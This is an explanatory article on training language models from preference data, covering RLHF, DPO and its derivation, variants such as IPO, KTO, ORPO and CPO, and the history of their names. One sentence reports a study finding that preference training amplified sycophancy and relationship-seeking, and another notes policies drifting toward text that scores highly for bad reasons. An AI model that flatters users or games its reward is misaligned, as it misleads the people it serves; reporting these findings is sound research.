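# Preference fine-tuning and preference optimization: names for training language models on preferences, from RLHF to DPO

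## How a language model is trained on preferences

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on judgements that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Preference optimization usually means a narrower group of these methods, which adjust the model directly on those judgements. The best known is DPO, named after *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023).

Both names appear beside an older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), often for the same work. The name RLHF covers both a source of data, people's comparisons of answers, and an algorithm, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), which uses those comparisons to improve the model. DPO uses the comparisons without reinforcement learning. Some people kept using RLHF for all training on preferences, while others wanted a name that did not specify an algorithm. Nathan Lambert,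 in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as the dominant part of a stage he calls preference fine-tuning, or PreFT. Liu, in *Guest Lecture*, notes on a Stanford talk by the DPO co-author Archit Sharma, lists the same stage as "Preference optimization / RLHF".

### From text predictor to assistant

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about Jeb Bush, John McCain, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version of that model with further training, gave Bush's name and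 his dates in office and then stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes much of that gap. Developers collect good answers to sample prompts and train the model to reproduce them, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. However, someone has to write those answers, and they don't show the model what to avoid. Preference training compares whole answers, so the training data also includes the worse answer.

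Suppose the prompt is "Why didn't my bread rise?" One candidate answer is "Your yeast was probably dead. Stir a spoonful into warm sugar water, and if it doesn't foam, buy more." The other is "Bread rises because yeast gives off gas." A labeller picks the first. The record of that choice, called a preference pair, consists of the prompt, the "chosen" answer and the "rejected" answer. Training software takes data in this format. For example, the sample record in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for part of the TRL training library, has the prompt "The sky is", with "blue" as the chosen completion and "green" as the rejected one.

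Unlike in the sky example, both bread answers are true. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data* that "chosen" only means better than the alternative. The model can still learn from a pair when both answers are right or both are wrong. Comparisons are useful because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Labellers often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly uses only which answer they preferred.

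The word "human" in RLHF reflects how the method began, but the labeller is often not a person. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, most DPO training today uses preferences from a strong language model.

### Turning choices into scores

A single choice gives no measure of how much better the winner was. The usual way to get numbers out of choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r, and that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

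P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. It rises to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

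The Bradley-Terry model is more a convenient assumption than a finding about people. It cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also ask why a model they trace to matching players in games should suit language models. Players in a league face many opponents, but a language model's answer is typically compared with very few others, so its score has to come mostly from its resemblance to other answers.

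### The three stages of InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the recipe that later accounts treat as standard RLHF. The OpenAI team started from the pretrained model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their method follows earlier OpenAI work on summarizing text.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.

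For the second stage, the reward model, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting yields a good deal of data. The researchers then took a fine-tuned model, removed the final layer that produces next-token predictions, and trained what was left to put out a single number for a prompt and an answer. The loss for each pair comes straight from Bradley-Terry:

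loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the rejected answer scores higher. At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in one training example. Even for the largest language model, which had 175 billion parameters, they used a reward model with 6 billion, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

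The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a test with the labellers split into groups, reward models correctly predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labellers in a group left out of training 69.6% of the time. The reward models thus agreed with the labellers about as often as the labellers agreed with each other, but their scores could still easily be wrong on any given answer.

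The third stage was reinforcement learning, on about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The language model, called the policy here, generates an answer, and the reward model scores it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable, while limiting how much any one update can change it. Ordinary gradient training does not work here because generating text means picking discrete tokens, and the score cannot be differentiated through those picks. PPO also needs a value function, another network that estimates the expected reward. Training therefore requires the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value function. It is called online training because the policy keeps generating the answers it is trained on.

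Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

### What the reinforcement learning maximizes

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model, the frozen copy from the end of supervised fine-tuning. (Both depend on the prompt, which the notation leaves out.) The objective is then:

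maximize: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the policy favours answers that are improbable under the reference.

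The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to answers of the kind the labellers saw. Without the penalty, training could move the policy far from those answers, toward text that scores highly for bad reasons. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since a policy that maximized reward alone could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The number β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset each unit of drift. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token. In their final models, they also added a third term, which continued some ordinary next-token training to prevent declines on standard language benchmarks. Most later work omits that term.

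### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues, who were mostly at Stanford, started from the same objective and asked what its solution looks like. For one prompt, the quantity to maximize is the average, over the policy's answers, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimize. Since r(y)/β is the same as log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

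minimize the average of log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)) )

This would be a KL divergence between π and the expression below the line, if that expression were a probability distribution. It is not, because its values do not add up to 1. Let Z be their sum over all possible answers. Dividing by Z makes a proper distribution and leaves behind a term, −log Z, that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy, π⋆, must be:

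π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose there are only two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. The best policy then produces the better answer 73% of the time when β = 1, 88% of the time when β = 0.5, and almost always when β = 0.1.

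Earlier researchers already had this formula, but could do little with it directly. Z is a sum over every answer the model could possibly give, and nobody can compute that. The new move was to read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(y) = β log(π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the best policy and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. This is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

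Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. The chosen answer A and the rejected answer B respond to the same prompt, so β log Z appears in both rewards and cancels when one subtracts them. The sum that nobody can compute has dropped out:

P(A beats B) = σ( β log(π⋆(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π⋆(B) / π_ref(B)) )

What remains is to put the policy in training, π, in the place of π⋆ and to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

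loss = −log σ( β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B)) )

This is the loss of InstructGPT's reward model with a log-probability ratio in place of the reward. The loss takes about four lines of code. Training needs the preference pairs, the policy and the reference model. It needs no separate reward model and generates no text, so it can run offline, on a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand.

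Rafailov and colleagues prove that forcing rewards into this form rules none of them out, provided that the reference gives every answer a probability above zero. For any reward function, there is a policy whose log-ratio matches it up to a shift that depends only on the prompt, and such a shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The proof assumes that Bradley-Terry holds and covers only the ideal solution, so experiments are needed to show whether DPO and PPO reach the same policy from a finite set of pairs.

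### One pair, worked through

Take the two bread answers and β = 0.1, the default in the original DPO experiments. A model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so even a short answer gets a large negative number. Suppose that some way into training the figures are these:

| Answer | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
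| Chosen | −42 | −45 | +3 |
| Rejected | −50 | −48 | −2 |

The policy now makes the chosen answer about 20 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected one about a seventh as probable. The gap between the log-ratios is 3 − (−2) = 5. Multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.5, the sigmoid of 0.5 is 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. Treated as a reward model, the policy predicts a 62% chance that a labeller would pick the chosen answer. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical, both log-ratios were 0, the prediction was 50% and the loss was 0.693.

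A larger β lets the policy reach the same predicted probability while staying closer to the reference. A prediction of 73% requires a margin of 1, which takes a gap of 10 between the log-ratios when β = 0.1 but only 2 when β = 0.5.

The next training step follows the gradient of the loss, raising the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The size of the change depends on a weight, which is the probability that the policy, read as a reward model, still assigns to the rejected answer being preferred. For this pair the weight is 1 − 0.622 = 0.378, down from 0.5 at the start. It shrinks towards zero as the gap widens and approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin, so training concentrates on the pairs that are still wrong. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method that pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected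 one down without this weight. On a summarization task, the resulting model repeated the word "when" over and over.

The gradient pushes the chosen answer's probability up, but that answer can still end up less probable than it began, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the policy's log-probabilities were −47 and −55, the log-ratios would be −2 and −7, the gap would again be 5 and the loss again 0.474, yet both answers would have lost probability relative to the reference. Since the same parameters produce both answers, a step that lowers one answer's probability can also lower the other's. Lambert shows this in a training run of Olmo 1B, a small open model, where the chosen answers' log-probability drifted down while the margin grew. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the margin typically widens because rejected answers become less probable, rather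 than because chosen ones become more probable. Since probabilities must add up to 1, whatever both answers lose goes to answers outside the labelled pair.

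## Who uses which name, and the case for each

A developer who trains a model on preference pairs with the DPO loss could call this RLHF, preference fine-tuning, preference optimization or post-training. Other developers would understand any of these, but the names cover different amounts of training and imply different assumptions about the method.

### RLHF, the name that came with ChatGPT

RLHF became famous through ChatGPT. OpenAI credited the technique when it announced ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the version of his textbook dated 2 November 2025, Lambert wrote that soon after that release RLHF "encompassed all of post-training", meaning all the training that follows pretraining. In the current version, he writes only that RLHF accounted for much of the interest in the field early in 2023. The milder wording fits the history better, because developers built Alpaca, Vicuna,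 Koala and Dolly, the open chat models that drew attention in March and April 2023, by fine-tuning on example answers. StableVicuna, the first open model of that wave to be trained using RLHF with PPO, came out on 28 April. Many companies at the time doubted that they needed RLHF.

The name RLHF still carried prestige. When the Xwin-LM models appeared in September 2023, their developers announced that they had used RLHF but published no paper or details, so readers could not tell from the name what they had done.

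Lambert promotes a wider term but kept *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as the title of his book, which Manning published in print in July 2026. He values the question behind RLHF, which is how to get complex human values and goals into systems that people use every day. On this view, "human feedback" is the important part of the name, and "reinforcement learning" only describes how the work was first done. People who call DPO a kind of RLHF can also argue that it pursues the same objective, although others dispute that this is enough to make it RLHF.

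### Naming the data instead of the algorithm

DPO appeared on 29 May 2023, but Lambert found no clearly influential model trained with it until that autumn, when Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 came out. Developers then had two working ways to train on the same preference pairs, only one of which used reinforcement learning.

In *Aligning Open Language Models*, an April 2024 talk for Stanford's CS25 seminar, Lambert called preference fine-tuning "a term that I'm kind of trying to grow". He wanted a term that could include DPO, which has no reinforcement learning optimizer, as well as PPO. He described RLHF as a process with several stages, in which developers first train a model of preferences and then extract information from it.

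The next month, Lambert (2024) gave a lecture, *Life after DPO*, for another Stanford course, CS224N. One slide defines preference fine-tuning as using labelled preference data to fine-tune a language model, "either with RL, DPO, or another loss function", and describes RLHF as a specific technical tool for training models from human data. This description of RLHF doesn't mention a reward model or reinforcement learning, so it separates the two terms less sharply than the April talk did.

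Under the May definition, whether training counts as preference fine-tuning depends only on the data. A developer who fits a reward model to pairs like the two answers about the bread that didn't rise, and then runs PPO, is doing both RLHF and preference fine-tuning. A developer who applies the DPO loss to the same pairs is doing preference fine-tuning but, in the strict sense, not RLHF. A developer could also use the labels only to pick out the better answer and train the model to imitate it. This still counts as fine-tuning on preference data with "another loss function", although the model never sees the worse answer.

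Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Google DeepMind and UW-Madison defined the field just as broadly that April. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) covers supervised learning, reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, and contrastive learning, which includes DPO. The researchers wanted to find out which of these approaches matter and why. RLHF would have been a poor name for the whole field here, because they were partly asking whether reinforcement learning was necessary.

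Others had used the term before Lambert's talk, in which he spoke of growing it, not inventing it. A February 2024 paper on vision-language models, cited in *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), has "via preference finetuning" in its title. In January 2024, Hugging Face published a comparison of direct methods under the shorter name "preference tuning". It is unclear who first used either form.

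The shorter form, "preference tuning", suited survey writers, who needed a heading for a growing list of methods. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses it in the title. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) names RLHF and DPO as the two main techniques of preference tuning and also lists IPO, PRO, RRHF, KTO and SLiC-HF.

"Preference tuning" and "preference fine-tuning" both remain in use. The first appears in the title of *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), while *PRISM-X* (2026) compares "preference fine-tuned models" with models without this training. In that study, the fine-tuned models' first replies were 71 characters longer on average, and their replies over a whole conversation were 297 characters longer in total. The training also amplified sycophancy and relationship-seeking.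 A name based on the data works well in such a comparison because it identifies what is being tested, the effect of training on people's preferences.

### Where preference fine-tuning sits in Lambert's scheme

Lambert's textbook fits the labels inside one another. Post-training is the widest and has three parts:

- Instruction or supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the format of questions and answers and the basics of following instructions.
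- Preference fine-tuning, or PreFT, mostly shapes style and other qualities that people can recognize but find hard to specify. RLHF is a subset of it.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) improves performance on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or a piece of code.

The November 2025 version called the last part "Reinforcement Finetuning". That name would also have fitted RLHF, since InstructGPT's PPO stage fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning too. "Verifiable rewards" specifies where the reward comes from, which is how the method differs from RLHF. Lambert and his colleagues had coined RLVR in their Tülu 3 work in autumn 2024, and the November 2025 text already used the term elsewhere, so the change made the outline match the term he was already using.

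The scheme describes common practice, but some methods don't fit into just one part. In Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization, the model writes several chains of reasoning for a problem, and developers pair those that reach the correct answer with those that don't. They train on the pairs with the DPO loss plus an ordinary next-token loss on the correct chains, then repeat this with the improved model. The method is preference fine-tuning in that it trains on preference pairs, but a check on the answer determines the winner, as in RLVR, and there is no reinforcement learning optimizer.

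### OpenAI's narrower meaning

On 17 December 2024, OpenAI launched "Preference Fine-Tuning" for customers adapting its models (OpenAI, 2024, *o1 and new tools for developers*). OpenAI used the name for DPO alone. Customers supplied pairs of preferred and non-preferred answers, which could come from human annotators, A/B tests or synthetic data. OpenAI recommended the feature for subjective tasks such as creative writing and summarization, and supervised fine-tuning for tasks where customers could easily prepare the ideal output. In one early trial, Rogo AI, which makes an assistant for financial analysts, raised accuracy on its own benchmark from 75% with the base model to more than 80%.

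"Preference fine-tuning" was a practical name for OpenAI's product because customers choosing between it and supervised fine-tuning mainly had to know what data to bring, and didn't have to know what DPO stood for. But someone who had learned the term from OpenAI would be surprised that it includes PPO in Lambert's book.

OpenAI has since moved back toward the method's own name. Its current guide calls the feature Direct Preference Optimization, and customers select it by setting the job type to "dpo", although an OpenAI tutorial still refers to "preference fine-tuning jobs". OpenAI's *Deprecations* describes how the company is closing the fine-tuning service in steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. From 2 July it also excluded organizations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers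 can create jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. The closure also covers supervised fine-tuning, so it is not a judgement on DPO or its name.

### From one title to a family of acronyms

"Preference optimization" spread from the title of the DPO paper, though Rafailov and colleagues called the broader field "preference learning" and described DPO as a "simple RL-free algorithm" within it. By September 2023 other researchers were using the phrase on its own, as in the paper title *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*.

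Dozens of methods with names ending in "-PO" or "-TO" followed, some of which change only the loss. IPO, for example, addresses a weakness in DPO's use of Bradley-Terry, which converts a probability of preference into a difference in reward by taking the log-odds. A 99% preference becomes a difference of 4.6, a 99.9% preference becomes 6.9, and the difference grows without limit as the preference approaches certainty. If labellers always choose one answer, the difference can therefore overwhelm the penalty for moving away from the reference model. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. Hugging Face's software includes IPO as a setting in its DPO trainer.

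KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, changes the data as well. It takes single answers marked desirable or undesirable, so a thumbs-up on one answer and a thumbs-down on an answer to a different prompt are enough. According to Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the loss for one answer, before any weighting, is 1 − v, where

v = σ(β × (log-ratio − KL)) for a desirable answer

v = σ(β × (KL − log-ratio)) for an undesirable answer

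The log-ratio is the same as in DPO, but it is compared with KL, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall from the reference model, instead of with the other answer's log-ratio. The earlier bread example had log-ratios of +3 for the good answer and −2 for the bad one, with β = 0.1. If KL is 1, the good answer has v = σ(0.2) = 0.55 and a loss of 0.45, while the bad one has v = σ(0.3) = 0.57 and a loss of 0.43. The training set could include either answer without the other.

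KTO's inventors say it "does not need preferences", only a label marking each answer as good or bad. Surveys and software still group it with the preference methods, and Hugging Face calls its input "unpaired preference" data. The methods are grouped more by how they train, directly on judgements of answers, than by a strict definition of preference.

The acronyms are also easy to confuse, because "PO" stands for *preference* optimization in DPO but *policy* optimization in PPO and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm common in reasoning training). Hugging Face's index even lists the DPO papers under the heading "Direct Policy Optimization".

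"Preference optimization" suits people who develop these methods because it describes the goal without implying reinforcement learning. The term also applies beyond text, and the DPO survey cites work on images, speech, recommender systems and robots.

The weakness of "preference optimization" is that its literal meaning fits PPO-based RLHF just as well, and some people use it that way. Hugging Face's index, for example, credits GDPO, a reinforcement learning method, with "more faithful preference optimization".

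"Direct alignment algorithms" avoids that ambiguity. Rafailov and a partly different team used the term in the title of a June 2024 paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, and Lambert used it as a chapter heading. He defines the class as methods descended from DPO that take gradient steps directly on preference data without learning an intermediate reward model. The name excludes RLHF in the strict sense, which helps researchers compare the two approaches, but it includes the contested word "alignment".

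### How Hugging Face sorts the methods

Hugging Face's training library, TRL, shows how hard it is to keep names current. TRL stands for Transformers Reinforcement Learning, but the library has long included supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and Hugging Face now describes it as a library "to post-train foundation models". The blog posts listed in its documentation index, *TRL*, show a similar shift, from *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* in December 2022, through *Fine-tune Llama 2 with DPO* in August 2023 and *Preference Optimization for Vision Language Models with TRL* in July 2024, to a "Post-Training Library" in March 2026. The older terms still appeared after the DPO post, in *Putting RL back in RLHF* from June 2024.

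Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (31 March 2026) describes the changes as a series of eras. In the PPO era, the full InstructGPT set-up seemed indispensable. DPO and its relatives then made most of it optional, including generating fresh answers. With RLVR and GRPO, generating fresh answers became important again, but the reward now often came from a deterministic check.

In comparing TRL with other libraries, the same post separates "preference post-training", which includes DPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO, SimPO and IPO, from "RL post-training", which includes PPO and GRPO. PPO-based RLHF, which is central to Lambert's preference fine-tuning, falls outside Hugging Face's preference category because Hugging Face groups methods by algorithm, while Lambert groups them by training data.

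The documentation uses yet another division, between online and offline methods. This puts DPO beside supervised fine-tuning and puts Online DPO beside PPO. In late August 2026, a copy of the index from Hugging Face showed the following status for the main trainers:

| | Stable | Experimental |
|---|---|---|
| Online | GRPO, RLOO | PPO, Online DPO, Nash-MD, XPO |
| Offline | SFT, DPO, KTO | CPO, ORPO, BCO |

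KTO was still experimental in June. Hugging Face promotes a trainer when enough people use it to justify the work of maintaining it, or when the developers find a way to make it easy to maintain, so a trainer's status is only a rough sign of its popularity. Developers can also do RLHF by running GRPO or RLOO against a reward model fitted to preferences, so PPO's experimental status doesn't mean that RLHF is no longer used. Hugging Face describes the final stage of training for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, as reinforcement learning that fits the model to human preferences while preserving its reasoning.

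### Did the newer names displace RLHF?

As the broadest term, "RLHF" has lost ground to "post-training" rather than to any name built on "preference". In its December 2024 announcement, OpenAI called the new o1 a "post-trained version" of the model and used "Preference Fine-Tuning" only for one feature. A broader term became necessary as reasoning training grew. DeepSeek, for instance, used 147,000 GPU hours on reinforcement learning for R1, and much of that work rewarded correct answers, which neither "RLHF" nor "preference fine-tuning" describes.

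The "preference" names have gained most at the middle level, as names for all methods that train on preference data, but RLHF is also used this way. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes preference tuning as a type of fine-tuning and equates it with RLHF, which leaves no separate category for DPO. Lambert also observes that in casual use RLHF has become synonymous with several overlapping approaches. OpenRLHF, one of the libraries in Hugging Face's comparison, offers supervised fine-tuning and DPO as well as PPO, despite its name.

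Writers also still use RLHF in its strict sense when they need to contrast it with DPO. Even this sense varies in whether it includes supervised fine-tuning. The survey of multilingual models counts supervised fine-tuning as the first of RLHF's three steps, while Lambert's scheme treats it as a separate part of post-training.

None of these works counts how often people use each label. TRL's 3 million downloads a month don't measure this either, because they cover every method in the library. The documents suggest that what the names cover has changed, but they can't show whether people use "RLHF" less often than they did in 2023.

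| Label | Scope | Typical users | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, strict sense | A reward model fitted to preferences, then reinforcement learning | Researchers contrasting it with DPO | DPO and other direct methods |
| RLHF, loose sense | Any training on preferences, sometimes more | Applied researchers, software developers, the public | Which algorithm the developers used |
| Preference fine-tuning, preference tuning | Any fine-tuning on preference data; at OpenAI, DPO alone | Lambert, survey writers | Rewards from checks alone, as in RLVR |
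| Preference optimization | Usually DPO and its variants | Inventors of new methods, Hugging Face | Usually PPO-based RLHF |
| Direct alignment algorithms | Training on preference data with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning | Researchers comparing direct methods with reinforcement learning | RLHF in the strict sense |
| Post-training | All training after pretraining | AI companies, library developers | Any indication of data or method |

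## Whether the direct methods are a form of RLHF

Taken literally, the name RLHF excludes DPO. In the show notes to *RLHF 201*, a podcast interview with Lambert, Latent Space's hosts wrote that "DPO isn't technically RLHF as it doesn't have the RL part", but they still listed it among the new directions in RLHF research.

Lambert had already taken the other side in December 2023, in *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, a post in his newsletter, Interconnects. He pointed out that DPO solves the same problem as RLHF with PPO, which is to raise the reward while staying close to the reference model. When people complained that DPO wasn't RLHF, he replied that RLHF was already further from traditional reinforcement learning than DPO was from RLHF. In traditional reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. In RLHF, the model gives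 a single answer, which another model scores. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the task as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with one choice and one payoff. Lambert acknowledged this difference in the Latent Space interview, saying of language models that "it's not like we're doing real RL".

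Researchers disagree about whether DPO involves reinforcement learning. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, call it "an offline RL approach". Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, call it "RL-free" and use the name RLHF only for the two-stage method, though they note that others count DPO as a form of RLHF.

All sides describe the same algorithm, so the dispute is about what defines RLHF. If RLHF is defined by its procedure, it requires a reward model followed by reinforcement learning, and DPO has neither step. If it is defined by its objective, DPO counts as RLHF if it arrives at the policy that RLHF aims for, which experiments and proofs can test. If it is defined by its data, any training on people's preferences counts, whatever policy results.

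### How far the family stretches

Lambert expected DPO's successors to share its objective, at least until someone changed the loss so much that the theory no longer applied. Some successors soon changed it that much.

IPO changes the least. Call the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers the gap, which was 5 for the two bread answers. The DPO loss is −log σ(β × gap), and it keeps falling as the gap grows. The loss that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose has a fixed target instead. Apart from a constant factor, it is:

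IPO loss = (gap − 1/(2τ))²

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty, as β does in DPO. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the bread pair has an IPO loss of zero and training on it stops. The DPO loss for the same pair is still 0.474. It drops to 0.313 at a gap of 10 and 0.127 at a gap of 20, so DPO keeps widening the gap. The IPO loss is 25 at a gap of either 0 or 10.

The difference matters most when labellers always choose the same answer. Suppose the reference model gives each of two possible answers a probability of 50%. DPO pushes the winner's probability towards 100%, however strong the KL penalty is. IPO stops at 62% when the penalty strength τ is 1, and at 99% when τ is 0.1. IPO keeps RLHF's KL penalty but replaces the reward with the probability that labellers prefer an answer to a typical alternative. A developer could also pursue that goal with reinforcement learning.

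*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a fixed target also has a drawback, because the target is relative to the reference model. If that model favours the rejected answer by 8 units of log-probability, a policy that meets a target of 5 still favours the rejected answer by 3. The IPO loss is then zero, yet the policy is about 20 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the chosen one.

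KTO drops the pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, add a weight λ, which can differ for good and bad answers, to the version of the loss given earlier:

KTO loss = λ × (1 − v)

As before, v compares the answer's log-ratio with KL, the policy's overall drift from the reference model. The shape of the loss comes from prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. The KL term serves as that reference point. KTO estimates it without generating text by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. KTO keeps the reference model, but its objective differs from RLHF's because it maximizes the assumed value of single answers.

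ORPO drops the reference model. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small model on only the chosen answers in a preference dataset, and the rejected answers became more probable too, because nothing in the loss discouraged them. Their method adds a penalty:

ORPO loss = SFT loss − λ × log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) )

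The odds of an answer are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If P is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, their ratio is 4, and the penalty before weighting is 0.223. Weighted by λ = 0.1, the value the researchers used for Mistral 7B, the penalty adds only 0.022 to a supervised loss of 0.693. ORPO still needs preference pairs, but it combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage.

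CPO comes from machine translation, where Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024). A model that imitates human translations can't learn to reject the errors in them, as *InPars+* (2025) explains. Xu and colleagues therefore collected three translations of each text, one by a person, one by GPT-4 and one by the model in training, and an automatic quality measure determined which to prefer. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives the loss as:

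CPO loss = −log σ( β × (log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)) ) − log π(chosen)

The first term of the CPO loss is the DPO loss without the reference model, and the second rewards imitation of the chosen answer. For the bread pair, the policy's log-probabilities were −42 for the chosen answer and −50 for the rejected one, a difference of 8. The reference model already favoured the chosen answer by 3, which DPO subtracts from the 8, while CPO uses the full difference.

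| Method | Data | Reference model | What remains of RLHF's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | The reward and the KL penalty |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | The KL penalty, with another reward |
| KTO | Single answers | Yes | A KL term, used as a baseline |
| CPO | Pairs | No | The Bradley-Terry comparison |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | A comparison of chosen and rejected answers |

Lambert's argument from a shared objective therefore covers DPO and, on a generous reading, IPO. It does not cover CPO and ORPO, which have no penalty for moving away from a reference model. Anyone who calls those two RLHF is classifying them by their training data.

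The definition by procedure also has borderline cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied PPO's loss to a fixed set of answers, with a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. Their method uses the loss function of a reinforcement learning algorithm, but it has no reward model and the policy generates no answers during training. It did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, a Llama model with 30 billion parameters. They admit that calling it PPO is "somewhat imprecise".

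### PPO and DPO on the same data

The first comparisons were inconclusive. In December 2023 the DPO co-author Archit Sharma posted results for DPO, IPO and a third variant on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, in which all three performed about the same. Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO in January 2024. Both tests compared direct methods only with one another, so they couldn't show whether leaving out reinforcement learning hurt performance. Nvidia had found a slight advantage for PPO, but Lambert notes in his post that Nvidia trained DPO with a learning rate well above those that had worked elsewhere. He thought the successful DPO models owed more to their data and settings than to the algorithm.

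Ivison and colleagues ran a more careful test in June 2024. Starting from Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, they trained one version with DPO and one with PPO on each of five preference datasets. They trained the PPO reward models on the same pairs that DPO used. Across 11 benchmarks, PPO led by 0.7 points overall. It was ahead by an average of 1.3 points in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness.

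The averages combine very different results from the five datasets. Nearly all of PPO's safety advantage came from conversations collected on Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers compare models. Training on them cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within a point of each other. PPO's deficit in truthfulness also came largely from one dataset, and on UltraFeedback, the best of the five, PPO was 2.2 points ahead. The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may account for some of their gain in mathematics.

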